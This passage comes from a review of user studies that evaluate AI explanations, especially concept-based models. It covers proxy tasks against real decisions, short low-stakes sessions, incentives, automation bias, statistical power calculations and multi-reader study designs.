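| Distinction: picked the true species from four | 43.4% | 40.4% | 39.4% | 25.3% |
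| Distinction: picked the species the model predicted | 51.5% | 38.4% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| Agreement: balanced accuracy | 53.4% | 64.6% | 54.7% | 50.8% |

The two HIVE tasks favoured different methods, even with the same people and dataset. IsoPartFormer led on the distinction task, but only its advantage over PDiscoFormer in picking the true species was significant (p = 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Grad-CAM led on the agreement task, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix.

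Tomczyk and colleagues told participants to pick the true species and warned them that the model could be wrong. They then counted how often participants' answers matched the model's and called this "simulatability". They conclude from it that people can anticipate IsoPartFormer's decisions best, although they never asked participants to anticipate a model's decisions.

When a model is wrong, an explanation that reveals its reasoning well can, for that reason, lead people into its mistakes. The published percentages imply that IsoPartFormer was wrong in 50 of the 99 distinction questions, and that participants chose its wrong species in 23 of those 50 and the true one in 15. With Grad-CAM, participants chose the model's wrong species in 14 of 50 and the true one in 16. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the methods, but the 23 answers that counted as successes for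 simulatability would have been misidentified birds in a real decision.

### One simulated AI, two tasks

The most direct evidence on whether proxy tasks predict decisions comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who tested the same explanations in both kinds of task. Their participants, US adults on Mechanical Turk, saw 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in six cases.

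Each participant who received explanations saw "inductive" ones for half of the photographs and "deductive" ones for the other half. Inductive explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI identified as similar. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, such as avocado and bacon. These lists resemble concept explanations because they name things that a person can look for in the picture. Unlike a CBM's concepts, they came with no weights, and participants could not correct them.

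In the proxy experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation instead and gave their own answer. Of its 102 participants, 18 had no AI, 19 saw recommendations alone and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 183 | 102 (65 with explanations) |
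| Trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Mean trust out of 5, examples | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Mean trust out of 5, ingredients | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task of predicting the AI's output trusted and preferred the version with examples, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred the version with ingredients. A developer relying on the proxy experiment would have picked the design that people making decisions liked less.

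In the decision experiment, people favoured explanations based on ingredients over those based on examples, but they did better with examples when the AI was wrong, deciding correctly 63% of the time compared with 48% with ingredients (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, accuracy was similar (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Trust and preference were therefore misleading guides to which explanation better protected people from the AI's errors, even when measured in the same experiment as the decisions.

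The proxy task did not show that gap. Participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either explanation. However, the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference, because participants knew the true fat content and could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right.

Explanations seemed to help with decisions. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. The difference between the last two was significant (p = 0.02), but the test appears to have treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, which overstates the certainty. People with explanations also did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people with recommendations alone caught the AI's errors, so it is unclear whether adding ingredient lists made people better or worse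 at catching them.

### Attention as the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the difference. In the proxy task, people have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do. When making a decision, they are trying to get the answer right and can skip the explanation if it looks like work. Participants in the proxy experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples, and 61% said the lists required more thought. The researchers suspect that decision-makers avoided this effort by accepting the AI's answer. People may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI, they add.

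The proxy experiment provides some evidence against a simpler explanation, that wrong examples are easier to spot than wrong ingredients. A photograph of sweet potato fries beside a plate of churros, for instance, might stand out more than a wrong word in a list. But when participants had to say after every question whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients, they accepted about half of the wrong ones in both cases (47% and 50%). The gap appeared only when they did not have to look, as the effort account predicts. However, the researchers did not measure attention directly, for example by tracking what people looked at.

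In a third study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Unexpectedly, eight of them preferred the examples and nine said they trusted them more, as in the proxy experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people attend to them, which made the decision task more like a proxy task. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If people had no preference, a split of eight to three or wider would occur by chance about 23% of the time, and graduate students in a laboratory differ from crowdworkers in other ways.

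If thinking aloud changes how much attention people give to explanations, it affects many studies of concept tools. In the study for *ConceptExplainer* (2022), ten people, nine of them graduate students, thought aloud while exploring what a neural network had learned. Their comments can show which parts of the tool confused them, but are a poor guide to how much attention people would give the same explanations when working silently. One of Buçinca and colleagues' participants said of the ingredient lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why", which also applies to many concept displays.

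### How far the food experiments generalise

Buçinca and colleagues recruited separate samples for the proxy and decision experiments rather than assigning people to them at random. The proxy experiment paid $2 and took seven minutes on average, or about $17 an hour, while the decision experiment paid $5 and took ten, or about $30 an hour. Better pay may have attracted different workers or made them more careful. The preference questions also differed slightly, because people in the proxy experiment had to imagine using the AI to judge meals, which people in the decision experiment had just done.

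The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. A simple comparison of the published percentages gives p < 0.001 for the change in preference, and the researchers found the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same setup. A repeat with the same difference in pay would also reproduce any effect of pay. Still, it is hard to see why higher pay would make people like ingredient lists more but leave them worse at catching errors with them.

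A bigger limit is that this evidence covers only one subject area, one simulated AI and two explanation formats. Participants could not intervene on the ingredient lists, and clicking might hold people's attention in a way that reading does not, although many of Bogani and colleagues' participants never clicked. A direct test would show everyone the same sparrows and concept boxes, pay everyone equally and randomly assign people either to predict the model's label or to identify the bird.

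The experiments therefore show that a proxy task can mislead researchers about which explanation people will trust and prefer, and can miss a difference in how well people catch errors. They do not show how often this happens. For accuracy, the proxy task found no difference between the two explanations, so it did not rank them in the wrong order.

### When a proxy task is the right choice

The usual defence of proxy tasks is that they are cheap. One of HIVE's studies of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 participants. At that price, researchers can compare many versions of an explanation and save doctors' time for the best one. Kim and colleagues say the main obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a study, both of which their published code reduces.

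Proxy tasks can also show why an explanation failed. Bogani and colleagues found no reliable overall gain from adding concepts to a label, but their decision task cannot show whether people misunderstood the concepts, ignored them or already knew enough without them. If a separate group could accurately predict the model's output from its concepts, it would be less likely that people had misunderstood the concepts and more likely that they had ignored them.

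The food experiments are a reason for caution about using proxy tasks to screen out explanations. The argument for screening is that an explanation people cannot follow with full attention is unlikely to help them when they are distracted. In these experiments, people were poor at predicting the AI's behavior with both kinds of explanation, yet those who saw explanations made somewhat better decisions than those who saw only its recommendations. An ingredient list can remind someone of the cream cheese in a cake without teaching them anything about the AI.

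Some users need to predict a model's behavior as part of their job. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to use needs to know how it will behave on new images. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* connects prediction tasks to this goal, which includes knowing when a model is likely to be right and what biases it has. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, makes a similar case for model evaluation and error analysis.

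*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that concept explanations can help with such work. The researchers recruited 531 people through Prolific and kept the 465 who passed their checks. Participants studied images with a model's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the model's output on new images shown without explanations, which could have revealed the answer. The researchers set up three situations, each with two similar animals.

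| Situation | No explanation, final session | VisionLogic's concepts, final session |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bias (husky or wolf) | 70.3% | 91.0% |
| Finding a strategy that is not obvious (otter or beaver) | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Understanding failures (kit fox or red fox) | 84.1% | 82.9% |

With the huskies and wolves, people who had seen VisionLogic's concepts did significantly better than every other group over the whole experiment. With the otters and beavers, they did significantly better than people who had seen the concepts of two earlier methods. But no explanation helped people predict the output of a model that confused kit foxes with red foxes. These results are encouraging for an auditor looking for a systematic bias, but less useful to a doctor, who needs to recognise the individual case in which the model has failed.

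Unlike the participants, auditors can also run the model on thousands of images and look at the results. In Sixt and colleagues' study of invented animals, people did almost as well with sorted images alone as with the best explanation. An explanation meant for auditors should have to beat that kind of baseline, and the people tested should include professional model auditors.

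## Short sessions and low stakes

A dermatologist who adopts an AI system may use it every working day for years. In studies of explanations, participants typically use a system for a few minutes, and their mistakes harm nobody.

In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the proxy task took 7 minutes on average and the decision task took 10. These times include the instructions and questionnaires, and work out to about 18 and 25 seconds per meal. The HIVE studies by Kim and colleagues took 6.6 minutes on average for BagNet and 6.9 for Grad-CAM, the two heatmap methods. The studies of ProtoTree and ProtoPNet took 10.4 and 13.6 minutes. The consent form for Geng and colleagues' study of similar animals gave an expected duration of 5 to 7 minutes.

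*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a much longer study with higher stakes, though it did not concern explanations. The researchers followed clinicians at one hospital for a year as they used a commercial AI system to plan radiation treatment for cancer. They wanted to know whether the clinicians' own skills would erode, which they could not have observed in a ten-minute session.

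### What ten cases can teach a user

To decide when to follow a model, users need some idea of how often it is right. Suppose a participant in the sparrow experiment learns after each photograph whether the model's label was correct, and counts eight correct labels out of ten. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of accuracies that fit this count. It contains every accuracy p for which

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

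The observed 80% must lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. This holds for values of p from about 49% to 94%, so the participant cannot tell a model that does no better than a coin toss from one that is nearly always right. The range narrows slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Cases with feedback | Correct labels | Plausible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 24 | 18 | 55–88% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
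| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

The second row matches the food experiments, in which the AI was right about 18 of the 24 meals. A professional who uses a system on 20 cases a day would reach the number of cases in the last row after ten weeks.

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the model will be used on. Researchers often choose the mix of cases themselves, as Bogani and colleagues did, so even a careful count can be misleading.

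Real participants also often know less than the participant in this example. Bogani and colleagues gave no feedback, partly because users often cannot verify a decision immediately and partly to limit learning from one case to the next. Kim and colleagues revealed scores only after the task, when several participants said they had done worse than they expected and none said they had done better.

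Withholding feedback is realistic for a single decision but less so for months of use. A dermatologist who removes a mole later gets a laboratory report, though they may never learn whether they were right about the moles they left alone. The Blackjack players in Furby and colleagues' study saw a running score, but a good move can lose in a game of chance, so the score was a poor measure of the quality of the model's advice.

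Concept explanations could partly make up for missing feedback. Ten sparrow photographs come with 60 concept values, and a participant can check many of them by looking at the birds, without knowing their species. After the ten photographs, the participant may have a fair idea of how well the model detects a striped chest, even if they know little about how it weighs the stripes in its prediction.

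One questionnaire result fits this idea. In both of Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people who had changed at least one concept agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than the label-only group did. On a seven-point scale, the medians were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. The people who changed concepts may have noticed the model's mistakes while checking them. But this was one question out of eight, and the difference appeared only when the researchers excluded people who never clicked, so it has the same self-selection problem as their accuracy results.

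People learn little about rare errors in short sessions. If a model errs in 1% of cases, a person who sees ten cases has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of seeing at least one error. In a group of 85 people who each see ten cases, about eight would see an error. A person would need to see about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Researchers get around this by showing more errors than the model normally makes, as in the email experiment, so that they can measure how people respond to them. But participants who see an error in every fifth case have more reason to stay alert than a doctor whose system has been right all month. These studies may therefore overestimate how often people catch errors when they use accurate systems daily.

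### Interventions over the course of a session

Furby and colleagues checked whether people intervened less often as they went on. In the skin study, the number of changes per image fell sharply in the group with saliency maps, while in the group without them it fell at first and then recovered. The Blackjack players also made fewer changes over time when the model had read the cards correctly, apart from a jump in game 13 in one group. When the model had misread the cards, they kept making about two changes per move.

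The researchers conclude that people first explore how the model reacts, then intervene only where they need to. The steady rate on misread cards supports this, since players who had lost interest would probably have stopped correcting those as well. But the trends come from few people. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, and two doctors made almost 60 of the 93 changes in the skin study.

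If the researchers are right, a session of 10 or 15 cases is mostly the exploratory phase. The average number of interventions in such a session would then overstate how often an experienced user would intervene, and would be weak evidence of whether that user would still correct the concepts that matter.

### Use over days and weeks

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them medical. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change their behaviour as they keep using an algorithm. The paper defines four effects that researchers can measure at any point in a series of cases. It shows how they differ with an invented example that gives the accuracy of four groups of doctors on their 500th case.

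| Doctors' use of the AI | Accuracy on case 500 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 75% |
| Have it for the first time | 83% |
| Have had it on every case | 78% |
| Had it until now, then lost it | 71% |

The immediate effect is the gain for doctors who receive the AI for the first time, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between doctors who have always had it and those who have just received it, here −5 points. These add up to the global effect of 3 points, the difference between always having the AI and never having it. The skilling effect compares doctors who have lost the AI with those who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which means the doctors have become worse at working alone.

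The habituation effect is zero by definition on a participant's first case and has little time to grow over the next nine. A ten-case session therefore measures something close to the immediate effect, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know the global effect.

Habituation could make people rely on an AI's advice more or less. Wang and Baiocchi model users who accept advice more and more readily, users who increasingly ignore it, and users who gradually learn when to trust it. They also cite evidence that an algorithm's early mistakes can make people sceptical of its later advice, which matters for short experiments in which everyone sees the errors at the same points. In the food experiments, the AI made its first error on the fourth meal for every participant. People might have relied on it more if it had been right about the first 20 meals.

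*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarises several studies of repeated use. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time, though they recognised its imperfections. In a series of legal decisions, people's trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when the errors occurred. Chess players who received AI feedback improved or stagnated depending on how they used it. The paper notes that such work focuses on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and leaves open whether they keep their ability to reason without it. *Missing Pieces* (2024) describes another longer trial, in which gig drivers used an AI scheduling aid on seven days within two weeks. The trial examined how different ways of showing uncertainty affected the drivers' trust over time.

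None of these longer studies tested concept explanations. If doctors came to trust a CBM as the logistics professionals came to trust their system, they might stop checking the concepts. But practice could also encourage them to keep checking, because they might learn to read a list of concepts with almost no effort.

Researchers could study this with crowdworkers before asking doctors for months of their time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, recruited people through Prolific for five sessions that averaged 26 minutes each. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five. At $20 an hour, the five sessions cost about $43 per person. At the pace of the food decisions, participants could complete about 300 cases in that time, enough for nearly everyone to see an error that occurs once in 100 cases.

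### What participants stand to gain or lose

Researchers usually create stakes with money. Bogani and colleagues paid participants £1.30, and their £5 bonus for the five most accurate people in each group averaged only about 29 pence per person in the final sparrow groups. The bonus also gave participants a reason to overrule the model that doctors don't have when they use a system that is usually right. Someone who accepted every label would have scored eight out of ten, almost certainly too low for the top five, so anyone who wanted the bonus had to disagree with the model at least once.

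*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Researchers paid bonuses in 52 of them. In 36, the researchers gave a purpose for using incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 discussed what effect the incentives might have had. The few experiments that varied the payment had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust in a model, at least within the narrow range it tested. The tasks and measures differed, so both results may be correct.

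Small payments cannot reproduce the harm that a wrong decision can do. In one scheme that Kaur and colleagues describe, participants gained 5 cents for a correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one, regardless of the type of error. A bonus could at least reflect the unequal harm of medical errors by deducting more for a missed melanoma than for a false alarm.

Other studies leave money out or ask people to imagine the stakes. Furby and colleagues replaced betting in Blackjack with a score. Kim and colleagues asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy for imagined uses with different levels of risk. Their participants said they cared about risk, but these answers don't show that they would check an explanation more carefully if something depended on it.

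*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* argues that participants without a stake in a task make less effort. It uses this to explain why studies of AI support in general disagree about automation bias, the tendency to follow an AI's advice over one's own judgement. The survey counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, although its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

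| Participants and task | Studies | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | Found |
| Domain experts, tasks unlike their own work | 2 | Found |
| Domain experts, realistic tasks | 3 | Found, but much weaker |
| Domain experts, tasks that fit their work | 4 | Not found |

The pattern fits the argument and is a good reason to doubt that professionals over-rely as much as crowdworkers do. But the groups differed in more than their stake in the outcome. The experts knew more about the subject, and most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder. To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers would have to vary the stakes for similar people doing the same task.

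Professionals also take mental shortcuts. The survey's third group contains experts who over-relied on AI in realistic tasks, and Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) shows one possible shortcut more directly. The researchers tracked people's eyes as they used an AI prototype, developed with experts, that recommended changes to nurses' shifts. When the recommendations came with explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or fewer recommendations and were no more confident in their decisions.

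The researchers suggest that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan. They also attribute the results partly to explanations that did not stand out enough, which is hard to reconcile with the shift in people's gaze. The study did not use concept explanations, but a doctor shown one could similarly read "atypical pigment network" on the screen and spend less time looking at the mole. Eye tracking in a study of CBMs would show whether people look at the image more or less when they are given concepts.

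Accountability could also make doctors either more or less critical of a model. A doctor who may have to justify a missed cancer to the patient, a colleague or a court might check the concepts more carefully, or might follow the model because agreement is easier to defend. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues held participants to account for their answers, so their results cannot show which effect is more likely.

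Participants also don't have other work competing for their attention, as professionals do. The survey links the mental fatigue of searching through images or text to greater automation bias, with people looking only at what the AI has highlighted. Bogani and colleagues excluded anyone who left the experiment's browser tab more than three times, but a doctor on a busy ward might well have to leave the screen that often during ten cases.

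## How many participants and cases a study needs

In the sparrow experiment, accuracy was 83% with changeable concepts and 79% with the label alone, a difference that was not significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real four-point benefit, because detecting such a small difference reliably requires much larger groups than its 85 or so people.

### Detecting a difference of four points

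Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means that one study in five will miss a real effect. They also choose a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

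n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For accuracies of 83% and 79%, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.166), or 2.41, and the denominator is 0.04², or 0.0016. Each group therefore needs about 1,500 answers. Detecting a difference of two points would take about 6,000 per group.

The formula assumes that all the answers are independent, but answers from the same person are not. Someone with a good eye for birds will get most of the photographs right, and someone who is rushing will get many of them wrong, so a person's tenth answer partly repeats what the first nine showed. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of answers needed:

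design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The answers are independent if ρ is 0, and if ρ is 1, ten answers from one person give no more information than one. With ten cases per person and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so each group needs about 2,200 answers, or 220 people.

The value 0.05 is an assumption, and researchers would have to estimate ρ from a pilot study or earlier data. The table shows how many people each group needs to detect the same four-point difference.

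| Cases per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 150 | 220 | 420 |
| 30 | 50 | 120 | 340 |
| 100 | 15 | 90 | 310 |

Each extra case a participant judges helps less than the one before. At ρ = 0.05, each group needs at least 75 people however many cases they judge. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, found a similar pattern when he simulated reaction-time experiments using real data. With the total number of trials fixed, testing many people on a few trials each usually gave more power than testing a few people on many trials each. This is a problem for research on experts, because recruiting more experts is much harder than finding more photographs.

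By the same calculation, the sparrow experiment had about a 42% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and only about 19% after correction for the six comparisons between groups. Bogani and colleagues used simulations to choose a sample size that would give 82% power to detect a small interaction between the type of support, the bird's true species and whether the model was right. A sample large enough to detect that interaction can still be too small to show whether concepts add anything to a label.

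They also analysed the data with a method that accounts for repeated answers from the same person. Ignoring the repetition makes results look more certain than they are. With 24 meals per person and ρ = 0.05, the roughly 2,000 answers compared in the food experiments would carry as much information as about 940 independent ones.

### What a study of twelve experts can detect

The 12 clinicians in the skin study by Furby and colleagues formed two groups of six and judged ten images each, which gives 60 answers per group. Turning the formula around gives the smallest difference that such a study can detect with 80% power. With an average accuracy p of 78%, it is

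2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / 60) = 0.21

The smallest difference the study can reliably detect is 21 percentage points if all the answers are independent. With ρ = 0.05, it rises to about 25 points, so an explanation would have to raise accuracy from about 65% to 90%.

Judging by the published standard errors, this study appears to have been more sensitive than the formula implies. The clinicians' scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, whereas independent answers would give about 13. This is probably because everyone judged the same ten images. If some images are easy for everyone and others are hard, people's totals differ less. With a standard deviation of 8 points, a study with two groups of six could detect a difference of about 14 points. But this extra precision applies only to those ten images, and a standard deviation estimated from 12 people is uncertain.

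The group that also had saliency maps scored 6.7 points higher than the other group (one-tailed p = 0.09). The standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +17 points for the difference, so the data are compatible with saliency maps doing slight harm, making no difference or helping a great deal.

A non-significant result means only that a study could not rule out zero effect. If an explanation raised experts' accuracy by ten points, only about one in five studies with two groups of six, ten images each and ρ = 0.05 would find a significant difference. Treating the other four as evidence that explanations don't work would be a mistake.

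To show that two conditions are practically equivalent, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) describes planning such a test to compare human readers of medical scans with software that imitates them. With four readers, the test needed at least 640 cases, 160 for each reader.

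Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With the same two groups of six, a difference has to reach about 18 points to be significant. If the true gain is ten points, every significant gain will overstate it by about eight points or more. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes a similar effect of selecting for significance in research on perception.

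### How large the studies are

The table applies the same method to three experiments with concept explanations, assuming ρ = 0.05 throughout. The number of Blackjack moves is estimated from the published standard errors.

| Experiment | People per group | Cases or moves per person | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furby and colleagues, skin images | 6 | 10 | 25 points |
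| Furby and colleagues, Blackjack | 13 | about 25 | 13 points |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | about 85 | 10 | 6 points |

The Blackjack players gained less from seeing concepts, about five points (p = 0.042), but combining groups allowed a comparison of 26 people with another 26. The test was also one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

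Bogani and colleagues criticise the size of the Blackjack groups and of those in an earlier study by Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), which tested concept explanations in two game-like tasks with 15 people per condition. A comparison of two groups of 15 has 80% power only if the difference between the groups is slightly larger than the standard deviation of people's scores.

Samples are also small in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, which covers all kinds of explanation, found an average of 34.5 users across 82 studies. The quantitative studies ranged from 3 to 223 participants, and 21 of them (51%) had 16 or fewer. Only six of those 21 listed sample size as a limitation. Most of the 82 studies involved people with medical training, so the samples are probably small because clinicians are hard to recruit. That is a good reason to run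 a small study, but its results are still less precise than those of a larger one.

### The reasons researchers give

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations of all kinds, published between January 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size, although the review accepted not only a power analysis but also a rule of thumb, a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Only 11 of the 220 studies were described as preliminary or exploratory, which would have been a reasonable excuse for the omission.

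Nevertheless, 150 papers (68.2%) drew conclusions about people, users or experts in general. One stated that people "prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations". Peters and Carman suggest writing "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer", which limits the claim to those who took part.

Of the 152 reviewed studies that tested only lay users, 107 showed no sign that researchers had checked participants' technical background, and 84 of those 107 still drew general conclusions. The check matters because people who know about AI respond differently to explanations. For example, a crowdworker who writes software for a living may find a list of weighted concepts much easier to read than a nurse would.

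The figure for general conclusions depends on a strict coding rule. A paper counted if it made one broad claim in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if it qualified its findings elsewhere. Many researchers use the present tense out of habit, so a sentence such as "explanations lead people to view errors as less serious" may not mean that they believe it of everyone. Still, two outside raters who applied the same rules to a quarter of the papers agreed substantially with the original coding (kappa 0.66 and 0.74).

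The counts of missing sample-size reasons and missing checks on participants' backgrounds reflect only what papers reported, so some researchers may have done the work without mentioning it. Peters and Carman doubt this for power analyses, since researchers who ran one would have every reason to report it. They also acknowledge that their search was limited to three databases and papers in English, and they did not separate papers that introduced a new method from those that compared existing ones.

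They report no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061), but this non-significant result does not rule out a relationship. The estimated correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.34, and it became significant when they left out papers without peer review (p = 0.027). Papers with broader conclusions may therefore have somewhat larger samples, but a larger sample does not justify a broad conclusion if the participants don't represent the people it covers.

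Peters and Carman propose three principles for journals:

- Authors should justify their sample size, with a power analysis where feasible.
- Authors should report relevant background, such as experience with AI, and explain which characteristics they controlled for.
- Authors should state the limits of their conclusions and say which people the findings apply to.

Some later studies only partly follow the first principle. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested a chatbot that explains loan decisions, calculated that it needed 244 participants, using the "default" effect size in a standard program. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) also assumed conventional medium effects. None of the three was specifically about concept explanations.

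With two groups, the default effect size is a difference of half a standard deviation. In a ten-case task with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.05, that is about eight percentage points, twice the difference in the sparrow experiment. A power analysis using this default would give 64 people per group, but detecting a four-point difference takes about 220 per group. A better starting point is the smallest improvement that would justify using the explanation, which might be well under eight points for a cancer diagnosis.

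### A precise answer about the wrong people

Recruiting more crowdworkers reduces random error, but not the bias that comes from testing crowdworkers instead of the intended users. Suppose concept explanations raise lay people's accuracy by six points but don't help dermatologists. An experiment with 100 crowdworkers per group might estimate the benefit at anywhere from 2 to 10 points. With 10,000 per group, the estimate would be very close to six and its narrow error bar would make it look trustworthy, but it would still overstate the benefit to dermatologists by about six points.

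Peters and Carman point out that a large sample can be homogeneous and therefore unrepresentative, and that a very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

A study of twelve dermatologists would sample the right population, but its margin of error would be so wide that the estimate might be of little use. Adding data from lay people can narrow that margin only with an assumption about how similarly the two groups respond.

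### Cases are a sample too

A study's conclusions are usually meant to apply to photographs and people beyond those it tested. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that psychologists often average each person's answers over all the items and then analyse only the differences between people. This treats the items as if they were the only ones of interest and can produce significant results that disappear with new items.

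Furby and colleagues averaged each clinician's answers in this way, so their tests do not account for the uncertainty from having only ten images. Bogani and colleagues used a model that let difficulty vary between sparrow photographs, but not how much concepts helped, so it may still understate the uncertainty about new birds.

Adding participants cannot make up for a shortage of cases. Judd and colleagues consider a design in which each condition uses different cases and the true effect is half a standard deviation. If differences between cases account for 30% of the variation, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20% with eight cases in total and about 70% with 32, however many people take part. Using the same cases in both conditions helps, because their difficulty then cancels out. Power is still limited if the explanation helps more with some cases than others, as it probably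 does when a concept is obvious in one photograph and faint in another.

The shortage of cases is worst for the model's errors. Bogani and colleagues drew each participant's ten photographs from a pool of 20, only four of which the model had misclassified, so their finding about how well people resist the model's mistakes is based on four birds, two of each species. The model had misclassified only about 11 of its 59 test photographs, and some of these may not have shown every feature clearly enough to be used. The email experiment used six misclassified messages.

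Drawing each person's cases from a larger pool can increase statistical power without giving participants more work. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people give 15 responses each. They can all judge the same 15 items, or each can judge a different 15, for a total of 450 items. The second design has more power if the items vary.

Sometimes a study can't get enough cases. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, notes that very few recordings exist of certain rare leopard growls, which limits what researchers can conclude from monkeys' reactions to them. A study of concepts for a rare skin cancer could face the same problem.

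Choosing very similar cases also increases power, but it limits how widely the results generalise. In an example from Judd and colleagues, researchers who edit facial hair out of photographs of faces can no longer generalise to unedited faces. Screening the sparrow photographs involves the same trade-off. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new items as well as new people, and often more items, to check that the original result did not depend on peculiarities of the first set of items.

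### Having each expert read many cases

Radiologists have long had to draw conclusions from small groups of specialists. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several doctors, called readers, each interpret many cases, often both with and without AI. Comparing each reader's results with and without AI cancels out differences in general skill between readers.

Having each participant judge cases both with and without concepts could make studies of concept explanations much more sensitive. Suppose 12 dermatologists each judge 120 images. If six see only labels and the other six also see concepts, the smallest difference the study can detect is about 16 percentage points, assuming a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between judgments by the same dermatologist. If all 12 judge half their images with labels alone and half with concepts added, the study can detect a difference of about 6 points with the same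 number of judgments. This assumes that concepts help every dermatologist equally. If the benefit varies between dermatologists with a standard deviation of five points, the smallest detectable difference is about 7 points.

Researchers can arrange the readings in several ways. None of the following studies tested concept explanations.

| Study | Readers and cases | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), on finding fractures in x-rays | 3 physicians, 116 examinations | Everyone read every case with and without AI, three weeks apart |
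| *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) | 15 readers, 45 cases in each clinical scenario | Each person read nine cases, three without AI and three with each of two systems |
| *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), on chest x-rays | 227 radiologists, 324 cases | Three designs, with either the same or different cases with and without AI |

The fracture study collected 696 interpretations, but they came from only three physicians, none of them a radiologist. The analysis accounted for the choice of cases but not the choice of readers, so its error bars apply only to those three physicians.

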